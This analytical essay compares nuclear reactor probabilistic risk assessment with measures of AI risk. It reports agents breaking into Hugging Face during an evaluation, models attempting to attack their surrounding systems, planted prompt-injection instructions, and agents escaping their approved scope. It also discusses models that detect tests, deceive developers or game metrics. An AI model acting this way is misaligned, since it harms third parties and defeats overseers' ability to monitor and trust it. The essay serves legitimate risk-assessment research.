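The staff found that earthquakes were the only initiating events important to both the reactors and the pools. They found nothing linking the dry casks to the reactors or pools except common initiating events. They analyzed one scenario involving both the reactors and the pools, an earthquake with shaking between 1.1 and 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity, which they expect about twice in a million years. Both reactors lose all power, water sloshes out of the pools, and the pools' steel liners leak. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated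 Site Risk for Two-Unit Site* that crews have about 10 hours to start adding water to the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying the containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and people.

The staff chose this strength of shaking because of that competition. In weaker earthquakes, the pools don't need extra water for days, and in stronger ones, radiation and wreckage would keep crews away from the pools altogether.

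The staff put the frequency of releases from both reactors and the pools at 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about once in 32 million years. Each such accident would cost between $8 billion and $51 billion, depending mostly on how long the newest fuel had been in the pools. The frequency comes from multiplying three numbers:

- the frequency of the chosen pairs of reactor releases, 0.82 per million years
- the chance that the pool liners leak, 10.5 percent
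- the share of the operating cycle that the scenario covers, 36 percent

None of these is the probability that the crews succeed, so the calculation in effect assumes that every leak leads to a release. The competition for pumps and people, which was the reason for choosing the scenario, therefore doesn't affect the result. The calculation also uses only two of the ten pairs of reactor releases that the staff had quantified for this earthquake. Using all ten would roughly triple the frequency.

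The staff analyzed only one scenario because time and resources were short, and they call the work a proof of concept. They did not calculate integrated site risk, the total from every source of radioactive material on the site, because they lacked estimates for some combinations, such as one reactor failing along with the pools, and expected the total to provide no new insights. That may be true for an engineer looking for weak points, but a regulator who wanted to limit the risk from a whole site would need the total.

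### What should a limit for a whole site count?

Site core damage frequency is the simplest candidate, but it counts an accident once however many cores melt, so it falls when reactors become more likely to fail together. If the reference site's two reactors always failed together, the site core damage frequency would fall from 2.9 to 1.5 per 10,000 years, but every accident would damage both cores. A regulator who limited site core damage frequency would also need to limit the MUCDF.

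A limit on the frequency of large releases from the site avoids part of this problem. It can include the spent fuel pools and count several small releases that add up to a large one. But it still treats a release just over the threshold the same as one ten times larger.

Site health risk comes closest to measuring the risk a neighbor faces, because it covers all the reactors together. The reference site would easily meet the NRC's objective for this risk. Two reactors at power give a person within 10 miles a cancer risk of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 6 percent of the objective. If the risks simply add, the site would need about 30 such reactors to reach it.

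The IAEA has published methods for assessing several reactors together but has not set a numerical limit for a site. One measure in its reports is the probability that an accident that damages one reactor's core also involves other reactors, which is 9 percent at the reference site. The IAEA's design requirements address coupling between reactors more directly by calling for each reactor to have its own safety systems.

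Ontario's nuclear stations were designed with four or more reactors that share a vacuum building, which draws in steam and radioactive material from a damaged reactor. The Canadian regulator requires operators to include effects between reactors in their PRAs, and Ontario Power Generation assessed the whole Pickering site before its 2018 license renewal. The numerical safety goals still apply to each reactor separately.

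South Korea has some of the world's most crowded sites. More than 3 million people live within 30 kilometers of the reactors at Kori and neighboring Saeul. When the government approved two more reactors there in 2016, opponents objected that nobody had assessed the combined risk. Korean researchers have since built whole-site models, including one for a six-reactor site.

Tightening each reactor's core damage frequency limit as a site adds reactors would affect small modular plants most. Suppose an owner replaces one reactor producing 3,600 megawatts of heat with twelve 300-megawatt modules, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. If the modules fail separately, the site has an accident about every 830 years. Each accident can release at most about a twelfth as much radioactive material as one at the large reactor, so the average release per year is about the same as for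 a large reactor with the same core damage frequency. A site-wide limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would require each module's core damage frequency to be twelve times lower, and the site's average release would then be a twelfth of what the same limit allows the large reactor.

That seems too strict if the purpose is to limit harm from radiation. A tighter limit could also lead owners to spread modules over more sites, which would lower the risk at each one but expose more communities. But an accident every 830 years would cause repeated evacuations and public alarm, even if each release were small. The best compromise is probably to keep a core damage limit for each reactor, where core damage has a clear meaning, and to limit releases or doses for the whole site.

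The US method for advanced reactors already works partly this way, because it counts accident frequencies per plant rather than per reactor. At the target line's average slope of −1.5, an accident that becomes twelve times as frequent has to meet a dose target about five times lower. A module with a twelfth of the radioactive material could still meet that target, as long as its accidents rarely spread to other modules.

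## What measures now stand in for harm in AI risk assessment?

Like reactor regulators before them, AI companies can limit either the harm itself or something that comes before it. So far they have mostly tied their safety rules to what a model can do. Researchers have tried to estimate the harm more directly, sometimes with methods taken from reactor PRA. The table lists the main measures as of late 2026.

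| Measure | What it counts | Unit of exposure | Nearest reactor counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Dangerous tasks a model can do | None | Amount of radioactive material in the core |
| Safeguard test | Share of attempts that get past a defense | One test attempt | Conditional containment failure probability |
| PRA for AI | Likelihood and severity of scenarios | A period the assessors choose | All three levels, mostly by judgment |
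| Misuse model | Attacks and losses | A year | All three levels, with some data |
| Incident count | Known cases of misbehavior | Usually none | Near misses |

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make serious harm easier. A company that uses one commits to having certain safeguards ready when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. The table paraphrases some of the current wording.

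| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm the company links to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | More frequent attacks by non-state groups |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
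| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Risks that emerge faster than the company can find them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Threats to international security and the balance of power |

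None of these thresholds includes a frequency of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't estimate how often a model at the threshold would cause such harm. The company tracks only areas where it can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It is in effect claiming that capability is a good surrogate for harm, but its framework doesn't support this with a calculation like the one the NRC published for core damage.

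The self-improvement thresholds do involve time, but they measure the speed of research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that speed, meaning two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. A company that had tripled its pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase. Anthropic also counts a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

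A model's capability is something like the radioactive material in a reactor, which limits how bad an accident can be but doesn't determine how often one happens. The comparison doesn't hold for misuse, because a more capable model also lets more people attempt an attack and makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The computing power used in training, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that need extra scrutiny, is an even less direct measure of harm. It resembles a reactor's thermal power, but nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its training as reliably as engineers can calculate a core's radioactive content from its power and operating history.

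### A model over the line

For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of the work for several weeks, then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold therefore triggered a review of safeguards, and the decision to release depended on that review.

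Some of the evidence about safeguards looks like Level 2 of a reactor PRA, since it measures how well a barrier holds once something challenges it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about a factor of five, from 41 to 8.5 percent.

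Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can look for weak points and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers, such as monitoring of risky accounts, that may stop a persistent user. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor estimate of how often the whole defense would fail.

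In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then ran another test, in which it gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from Astra's result is. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. With 1,000 tests, that figure would fall to 0.3 percent.

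OpenAI may soon change the thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August its framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to Astra two weeks later.

### Limiting risk or limiting capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might require that a model add less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Companies did not seem to use such thresholds at the time.

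Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on directly. The NRC staff followed the same order when they derived their limit on large early releases from the objective for early deaths. A company that doesn't set a risk threshold first can't show that its capability threshold is in the right place, because it hasn't stated how much risk it would accept.

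Anthropic's original 2023 policy came close to taking that step. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones continued.

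One of the industry-wide recommendations calls for a developer to make "a strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Like the NRC's rules for changes to a plant, this limits an increase in risk. But the NRC staff have numbers to apply, such as an increase in core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year. Without such a number, two reviewers of an AI company's argument could reasonably disagree about whether a 10 percent increase is significant.

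Google uses both capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Outsiders can check such a determination only if the company publishes the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

### Adapting reactor PRA

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to estimate risk for a whole AI system. The method comes with a spreadsheet, which was still an early test version in 2025.

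Assessors first look for hazards. Reactor analysts can draw on decades of operating records to list initiating events, but AI has no comparable record, so Wisakanto and colleagues use a taxonomy instead. It covers a system's capabilities, its specialized knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine each feature in the taxonomy at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. The harm can come from a system succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful. In more thorough versions of the method, assessors also examine pairs of features.

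Next, assessors trace a path from each hazard to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it in response to a later question, and then forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Assessors can trace this path forward from the feature, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

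They then rate severity on a six-step scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. For likelihood they multiply conditional probabilities along the path:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom band covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The seven bands in between span eleven powers of ten, so some cover more than a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

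Assessors choose the period that the likelihood covers, so two scores are comparable only if their periods match. Assessors also have to convert test results to that period. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, which assessors could use as partial evidence for one step on a path. Because 30 percent is a rate per attempt, assessors would also have to estimate how many attempts attackers make in the period.

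The method takes its trees, conditional probabilities and record of assumptions from reactor PRA, but mostly replaces component failure data and physical simulation with judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because analysts can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may fail in ways nobody has listed. They use wide bands to avoid false precision and accept that assessors may not reproduce each other's results.

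They also combine estimates differently. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the final score uses the highest well-justified estimate, which pushes scores up, whereas the NUREG-1150 team averaged its experts' estimates. But a system's headline score is the highest level of any single scenario, not a sum, and that can understate the total risk. If a system has 20 independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a 2 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 33 percent. That belongs in the top likelihood band, but the headline score would reflect only the 2 percent. If the NRC had reported core damage frequency this way, using only the most frequent initiating event, the Circa-2012 figure for internal events would have been 18 per million reactor-critical-years instead of 65.

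The spreadsheet also counts all the scenarios at each level, but adding them up might count the same event twice because the taxonomy deliberately allows categories to overlap. The paths also have no common midpoint like core damage, since a data leak and a biological attack share no stage at which analysts could stop and report a frequency.

### Modeling cyberattacks in numbers

The nonprofit SaferAI has come closer to estimating actual frequencies, but for a narrower set of harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by SaferAI researchers and collaborators, first estimates the risk from a type of attack when the attackers make little or no use of AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. Vicki Bier and Nathan Siu, who both have backgrounds in reactor PRA, advised on a related paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

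The team built the models as Bayesian networks, which link events through conditional probabilities. For the baseline, they used threat intelligence and past attacks, and one specialist reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they chose indicators such as scores on cybersecurity benchmarks and asked how a given score would change each part of the model. Nine cybersecurity experts answered in a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Language models supplied further estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The team combined all these inputs by Monte Carlo simulation and found that AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks, in ways that differed between types of attack.

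An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to attack | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Loss per successful attack | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected loss per year | $12 million | $43 million |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the expected loss is 3.6 times as high. The uncertainties in the factors also compound. If each of the four factors has a distribution that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with a 95th percentile three times its median, and the errors are independent, the 95th percentile of the loss is 81 times the 5th. If the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four factors together, the ratio would be over 6,000. For core damage frequency at the updated reference plant, it was 8.4.

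Of all the AI measures, this one fits the three levels best. Attempts correspond to initiating events, the chance of success to the failure of defenses, and losses to Level 3. The result is also expressed per year. But it covers all attacks of one type, not just those using one company's model. If three companies sell equally capable models, withdrawing one might hardly change the total.

A benchmark also becomes less useful for estimating risk as models approach its maximum score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so a formula that converts those scores into risk can't distinguish Astra from a much stronger model. OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 recent flaws, but experts would have to make new estimates of what a score on it means for real attacks.

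### Counting incidents

Real misbehavior by AI agents might seem the best evidence, because it doesn't depend on imagined scenarios. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. On October 9, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

A count becomes a frequency only when divided by exposure. Nineteen cases in a million agent runs would be about 1 in 53,000, and in a billion runs about 1 in 53 million. Runs may also be the wrong unit of exposure, since one can last seconds and another days. AI use is also growing much faster than reactor fleets. If agents misbehaved half as often per run but companies did ten times as many runs, cases would rise fivefold, and a developer could truthfully report safer agents while the public faced more incidents.

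It is also unclear what counts as one case. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting the attack as one incident leaves out its size, much as site core damage frequency leaves out how many cores melt.

The count also depends on detection. A core melt is hard to miss, but Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company's new monitoring covers every token, the small units of text a model processes. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. Such monitoring should uncover more cases even if the agents behave no worse. Reducing exposure can lower the count. After its October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which should reduce the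 number of cases there whether or not Claude's behavior improves.

Most of the reported cases did little damage, so they are closer to a diesel generator failing a test than to core damage. To score them as the NRC scores precursors, an analyst would need the probability that the remaining defenses would have failed too, and no accepted model provides it. The exposure figures should be easier to get. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, which could show the number of runs and hours behind each reported case.

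## Could an AI measure be tied to harm as core damage frequency is?

Regulators can limit core damage instead of deaths because water-cooled reactors meet four conditions:

- People can tell when a core has been damaged, and nearly every path to a large release passes through core damage.
- Exposure has a natural unit, the reactor-year.
- Analysts can put a defensible upper bound on the chance of death given core damage.
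- They can estimate the frequency from records of parts, such as pumps and diesels, without waiting for accidents.

The upper bound doesn't have to be accurate. The NRC's figure for large early releases was far too high for the reference plant, but a limit based on it can still protect people.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI governed broadly as nuclear power is. Developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the 1-in-10,000 limit on core damage as a precedent for setting AI risk thresholds. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They think nuclear methods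 have limited use for frontier AI because analysts can't list in advance the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote both the Touzet and Jackson papers, so the dispute is partly about how much work remains.

### Three candidate end states

An AI counterpart to core damage would have to be an event that comes before the harm. The table tests three candidates.

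| | Theft of a dangerous model's weights | Safeguards fail to stop a seriously harmful request | An agent takes a consequential unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people observe it? | Often not, because the original stays in place | In tests, yes; in use, only if monitoring catches it | Usually, if the logs are complete |
| Harm that bypasses it | Misuse of hosted or openly published models | Theft, and agents acting on their own | Harm that the user asked for |
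| Unit of exposure | One model held for a year | One serious attempt at misuse | One run, or one attempt within a run |
| Chance of harm given the event | Depends on the thief | Depends on the user's skill and resources | Usually tiny, occasionally large |
| Data on parts | Security tests | Tests of safeguards | Logs and benchmarks |

All three events appear in published work or legislation. The example further on uses them, for illustration, as surrogates with a frequency limit.

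**Weight theft.** Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a stolen model might run without any of the developer's protections. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence of a low rate. If ten companies had each held five such models for three years, that would be only 150 model-years of exposure. Even if no thefts had gone unnoticed, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 50 per model per year.

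Theft also fails the first condition badly, since a criminal who can misuse a hosted model or download an equally capable one doesn't need to steal weights. The chance of harm after a theft is also hard to bound, because a spy agency might only study the model, while a criminal group might use it at once.

Lawmakers have moved away from counting theft of model weights before it causes harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have required developers to report theft or escape of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In the replacement text published by the New York State Senate, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's SB 53 uses the same wording, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),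 and an analysis for the California Legislature lists this narrowing among the bill's amendments. Under a similar rule, a nuclear regulator would record core damage only if it killed or injured someone, and would probably have left out Three Mile Island.

California will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The required incident reports don't include exposure, so the summaries alone won't give a frequency.

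**Safeguard failure.** *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects tests of safeguards to expected harm. In its example, a developer hires testers to seek help with a set of harmful requests and records how many they get fulfilled in a given time. The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, to calculate how much expected harm the AI assistant adds beyond what would happen without it.

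Measuring effort improves on a refusal rate, which doesn't show what happens when someone keeps trying. Clymer and colleagues also give exposure a sensible unit by counting a misuse attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks on it. But they don't set an acceptable level of harm, and they rely heavily on expert judgment to link fulfilled requests to real attacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit for biological weapons.

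**Unauthorized action.** The closest match to a reactor metric comes from Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. At each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely, cause an effect outside its approved limits, or carry on. Bouke calls the third outcome scope escape and splits its probability into two parts:

chance of escape = chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that the attempt takes effect

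The second factor resembles the conditional containment failure probability. Analysts can estimate it separately if they record the attempts a barrier blocked. It depends on both the barrier and the action the agent chose.

An escape rate per run means little unless the developer also reports how many attempts the agent could make in each run. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of finishing and a 1 percent chance of escaping at each attempt, and either outcome ends the run. The chance of an escape is 9 percent if the agent is allowed 10 attempts and 43 percent if it is allowed 100.

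The rate also depends on what the agent encounters. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted misleading instructions in material agents might read. The failure being measured occurred in 20.4 percent of runs where the instructions reached the agent and 0.2 percent where they did not. The instructions reached the agent in 53 percent of runs, so the overall rate was about 11 percent. If they reached agents in only 5 percent of real runs, the rate would be about 1.2 percent. A developer would have to count these encounters much as a reactor analyst counts initiating events.

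Published data don't yet allow an AI measure to be tied to harm in this way. Of the 102 agent evaluations Bouke examined, 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification, but only 20 also treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. None reported everything needed to estimate the full model. For example, the overstep rate in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is the share of runs in which an agent acts on the wrong target or goes further than the task requires. It measures behavior clearly but doesn't give the probability of serious harm.

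Incident records could help estimate that missing probability. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, including 380 in which the agent itself acted. If none of those 380 actions had led to a catastrophe, and they were a fair sample, the chance of such an action leading to one would be below about 0.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Neither assumption is safe. Minor incidents are probably underreported, which would make the true chance lower, but future agents may be able to do more damage than those in the registry.

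### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI service may cause a certain kind of catastrophe no more than once in a million years, and that 1 in 100 consequential unauthorized actions would lead to one. Dividing as the NRC did gives

10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ per year

so the service may have one such action every 10,000 years. If the regulator knows only that the chance of catastrophe lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2, the limit could be anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 5,000.

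| Chance of catastrophe given the action | Highest acceptable frequency per year | Event-free years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 300 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,500,000 |

The last column is calculated from exp(−λT), the chance of seeing no events in T years if the true rate is λ per year. This chance falls to 5 percent when T is about 3/λ, so 30,000 years without an event would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ per year.

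A cautious regulator would use the upper bound of 0.5. The surrogate limit would be only twice the limit on the catastrophe, and almost as hard to check. If every order of magnitude in the range were equally likely, the average chance would be about 0.06 and the surrogate limit about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Narrowing the range would therefore help more than measuring the frequency precisely.

Nobody can wait 30,000 years to test an AI measure, but reactor estimates don't depend on such a wait either. The evidence that a particular plant's core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ comes from its parts.

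The same approach could work for agents. If the service makes a million agent runs a year, the limit of 10⁻⁴ per year is 10⁻¹⁰ per run, and testing it directly would take 30 billion event-free runs. The service would also meet the limit if agents made an out-of-scope attempt in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs and barriers let through fewer than 1 in a million of those attempts. Developers could check the first figure with 30,000 runs and the second with 3 million simulated attempts. Both tests are feasible for software, though the simulated attempts would have to resemble real ones.

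Splitting the barriers further would require even fewer tests but bring back the problem of failures with a shared cause. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times would together meet the one-in-a-million target, and a few thousand tests could check each. But if 5 percent of each barrier's failures came from a shared cause, both would fail together about 5 times in 100,000, which is 50 times the target rate.

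### Attackers who adapt and models that change

Attackers look for weak points and share what works, so last year's success rate may be a poor guide to next year's. Pipe breaks are easier to predict in this respect, because they don't become more frequent when someone finds a weak weld. Reactor PRA has no good way to account for such adaptation. The Level 3 project excluded sabotage, and the NRC instead requires plants to defend against a specified attacking force, called the design basis threat.

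That suggests that for AI, fixed security requirements could cover theft and deliberate misuse, while a frequency limit could cover agents acting outside their tasks. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. The two cases overlap, however, because an agent may itself search for a way past a barrier. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a controller that could rewrite its own logic while running.

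A separate difficulty is that a company may replace an AI model within months, before it has built up much exposure. Reactor owners also change their plants, as FLEX showed, and analysts update the plant's risk model instead of starting again. An AI developer could likewise carry over some evidence from the previous version, using the Bayesian formula described earlier for rare initiating events.

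Suppose the old model had no events in 30,000 runs, and analysts count each of those runs as a tenth of a run of the new model. After 1,000 event-free runs of the new model, the estimated rate would be 0.5 / (3,000 + 1,000), or about 1.3 in 10,000. Without the old model's runs, it would be 5 in 10,000. The weight of a tenth is a judgment, and Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements can shift the risk suddenly. As a partial remedy for safeguards, Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and act before the risk forecast for a month ahead crosses the limit. They admit that the month is an arbitrary estimate of the time a developer needs to respond.

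### When frequency and severity rise together

The amount of radioactive material in a reactor changes little from year to year, but a more capable AI model may make a harmful event both more likely and more damaging. In the invented example, if the frequency of unauthorized actions doubles from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per year, the service still meets its limit. But if the chance of catastrophe per action has also risen from 1 to 5 percent, the catastrophe rate is five times what the regulator allowed.

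Current risk models poorly capture how the frequency and severity of attacks can change together. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, risk modelers acknowledge that they treat all parameters as independent, though attacks could become both more frequent and more damaging once criminals find them profitable. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, AI can raise both the number of cyberattacks and their chance of success, but the main calculations keep the harm per successful attack fixed.

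The best reply is to set a different frequency limit for each level of capability. A model that could do more damage would get a stricter limit, just as a regulator concerned only with health could allow a microreactor a higher core damage frequency than a large plant. Companies' existing capability thresholds could determine which limit applies. Analysts would still have to bound the chance of catastrophe, but only for one class of models at a time.

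### Copies that fail together

Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, and they all share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one escape is 9.5 percent. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.01 percent, but all 1,000 escape. The average number of escapes is the same in both cases, so a regulator would need a measure of joint failures as well as a rate per run, just as it needs a measure of joint failures for a site with several reactors.

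Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from testing. If 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the copies behave identically on each task, the runs are worth only 300 independent ones and would show a rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the tasks, but they can't assume they have eliminated it. Bouke similarly notes that agents that never communicate can still fail together because they share a model or environment.

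### Who would set the goal?

The calculation starts with a limit on harm, and no government has set one for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have set their own. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. On this view, the nuclear example supports numerical limits, but not ones that developers choose.

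They somewhat idealize the nuclear history by presenting it as broad democratic deliberation. NRC staff proposed the core damage limit and appointed commissioners approved it. But the commissioners were public officials who did not sell reactors, and AI has no equivalent body with an agreed number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance.

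A goal needs both a severity and an acceptable frequency, and legislators have set only the severity. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For likelihood, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

The level of risk tolerated matters as much as who sets it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example tolerance of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 100,000 times looser than the one-in-a-million limit in the worked example. If 1 in 100 of some observable event led to such damage, the surrogate limit would be ten events a year, which a regulator could check from ordinary incident reports. Many people would find a 10 percent chance unacceptable, but a stricter goal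 takes far more evidence to verify.

### Metrics that invite gaming

A company judged on its number of unauthorized actions could lower that number by authorizing more actions or by giving its agents easier work. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that one kind of out-of-scope behavior, coordination between agents, was about 47 times as common on tasks that agents never solved as on tasks they did. If the unsolved tasks fell from 10 percent of the workload to 1 percent, the overall rate of coordination would drop by almost three quarters with no change in the agents.

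Reactor metrics have similar weaknesses. For example, a containment ratio improves when harmless core melts become more common. Regulators address these weaknesses partly by using more than one measure and sending inspectors. For AI, outsiders could define what counts as authorized, fix the mix of test tasks and collect reports from victims, who may notice what a developer misses or delays reporting. Hugging Face announced the July break-in days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

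The harder problem is that the system being tested may affect the result. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, points out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in mature fields the assessed system can't subvert its own assessment. A diesel generator doesn't run better because it is being inspected, but workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that AI models may recognize an evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 30,000 clean test runs provide almost no evidence about its behavior in use.

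SB 53 partly addresses this. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But developers can report only the deception they discover, so a low count could mean either that models rarely deceive them or that their monitoring is poor.
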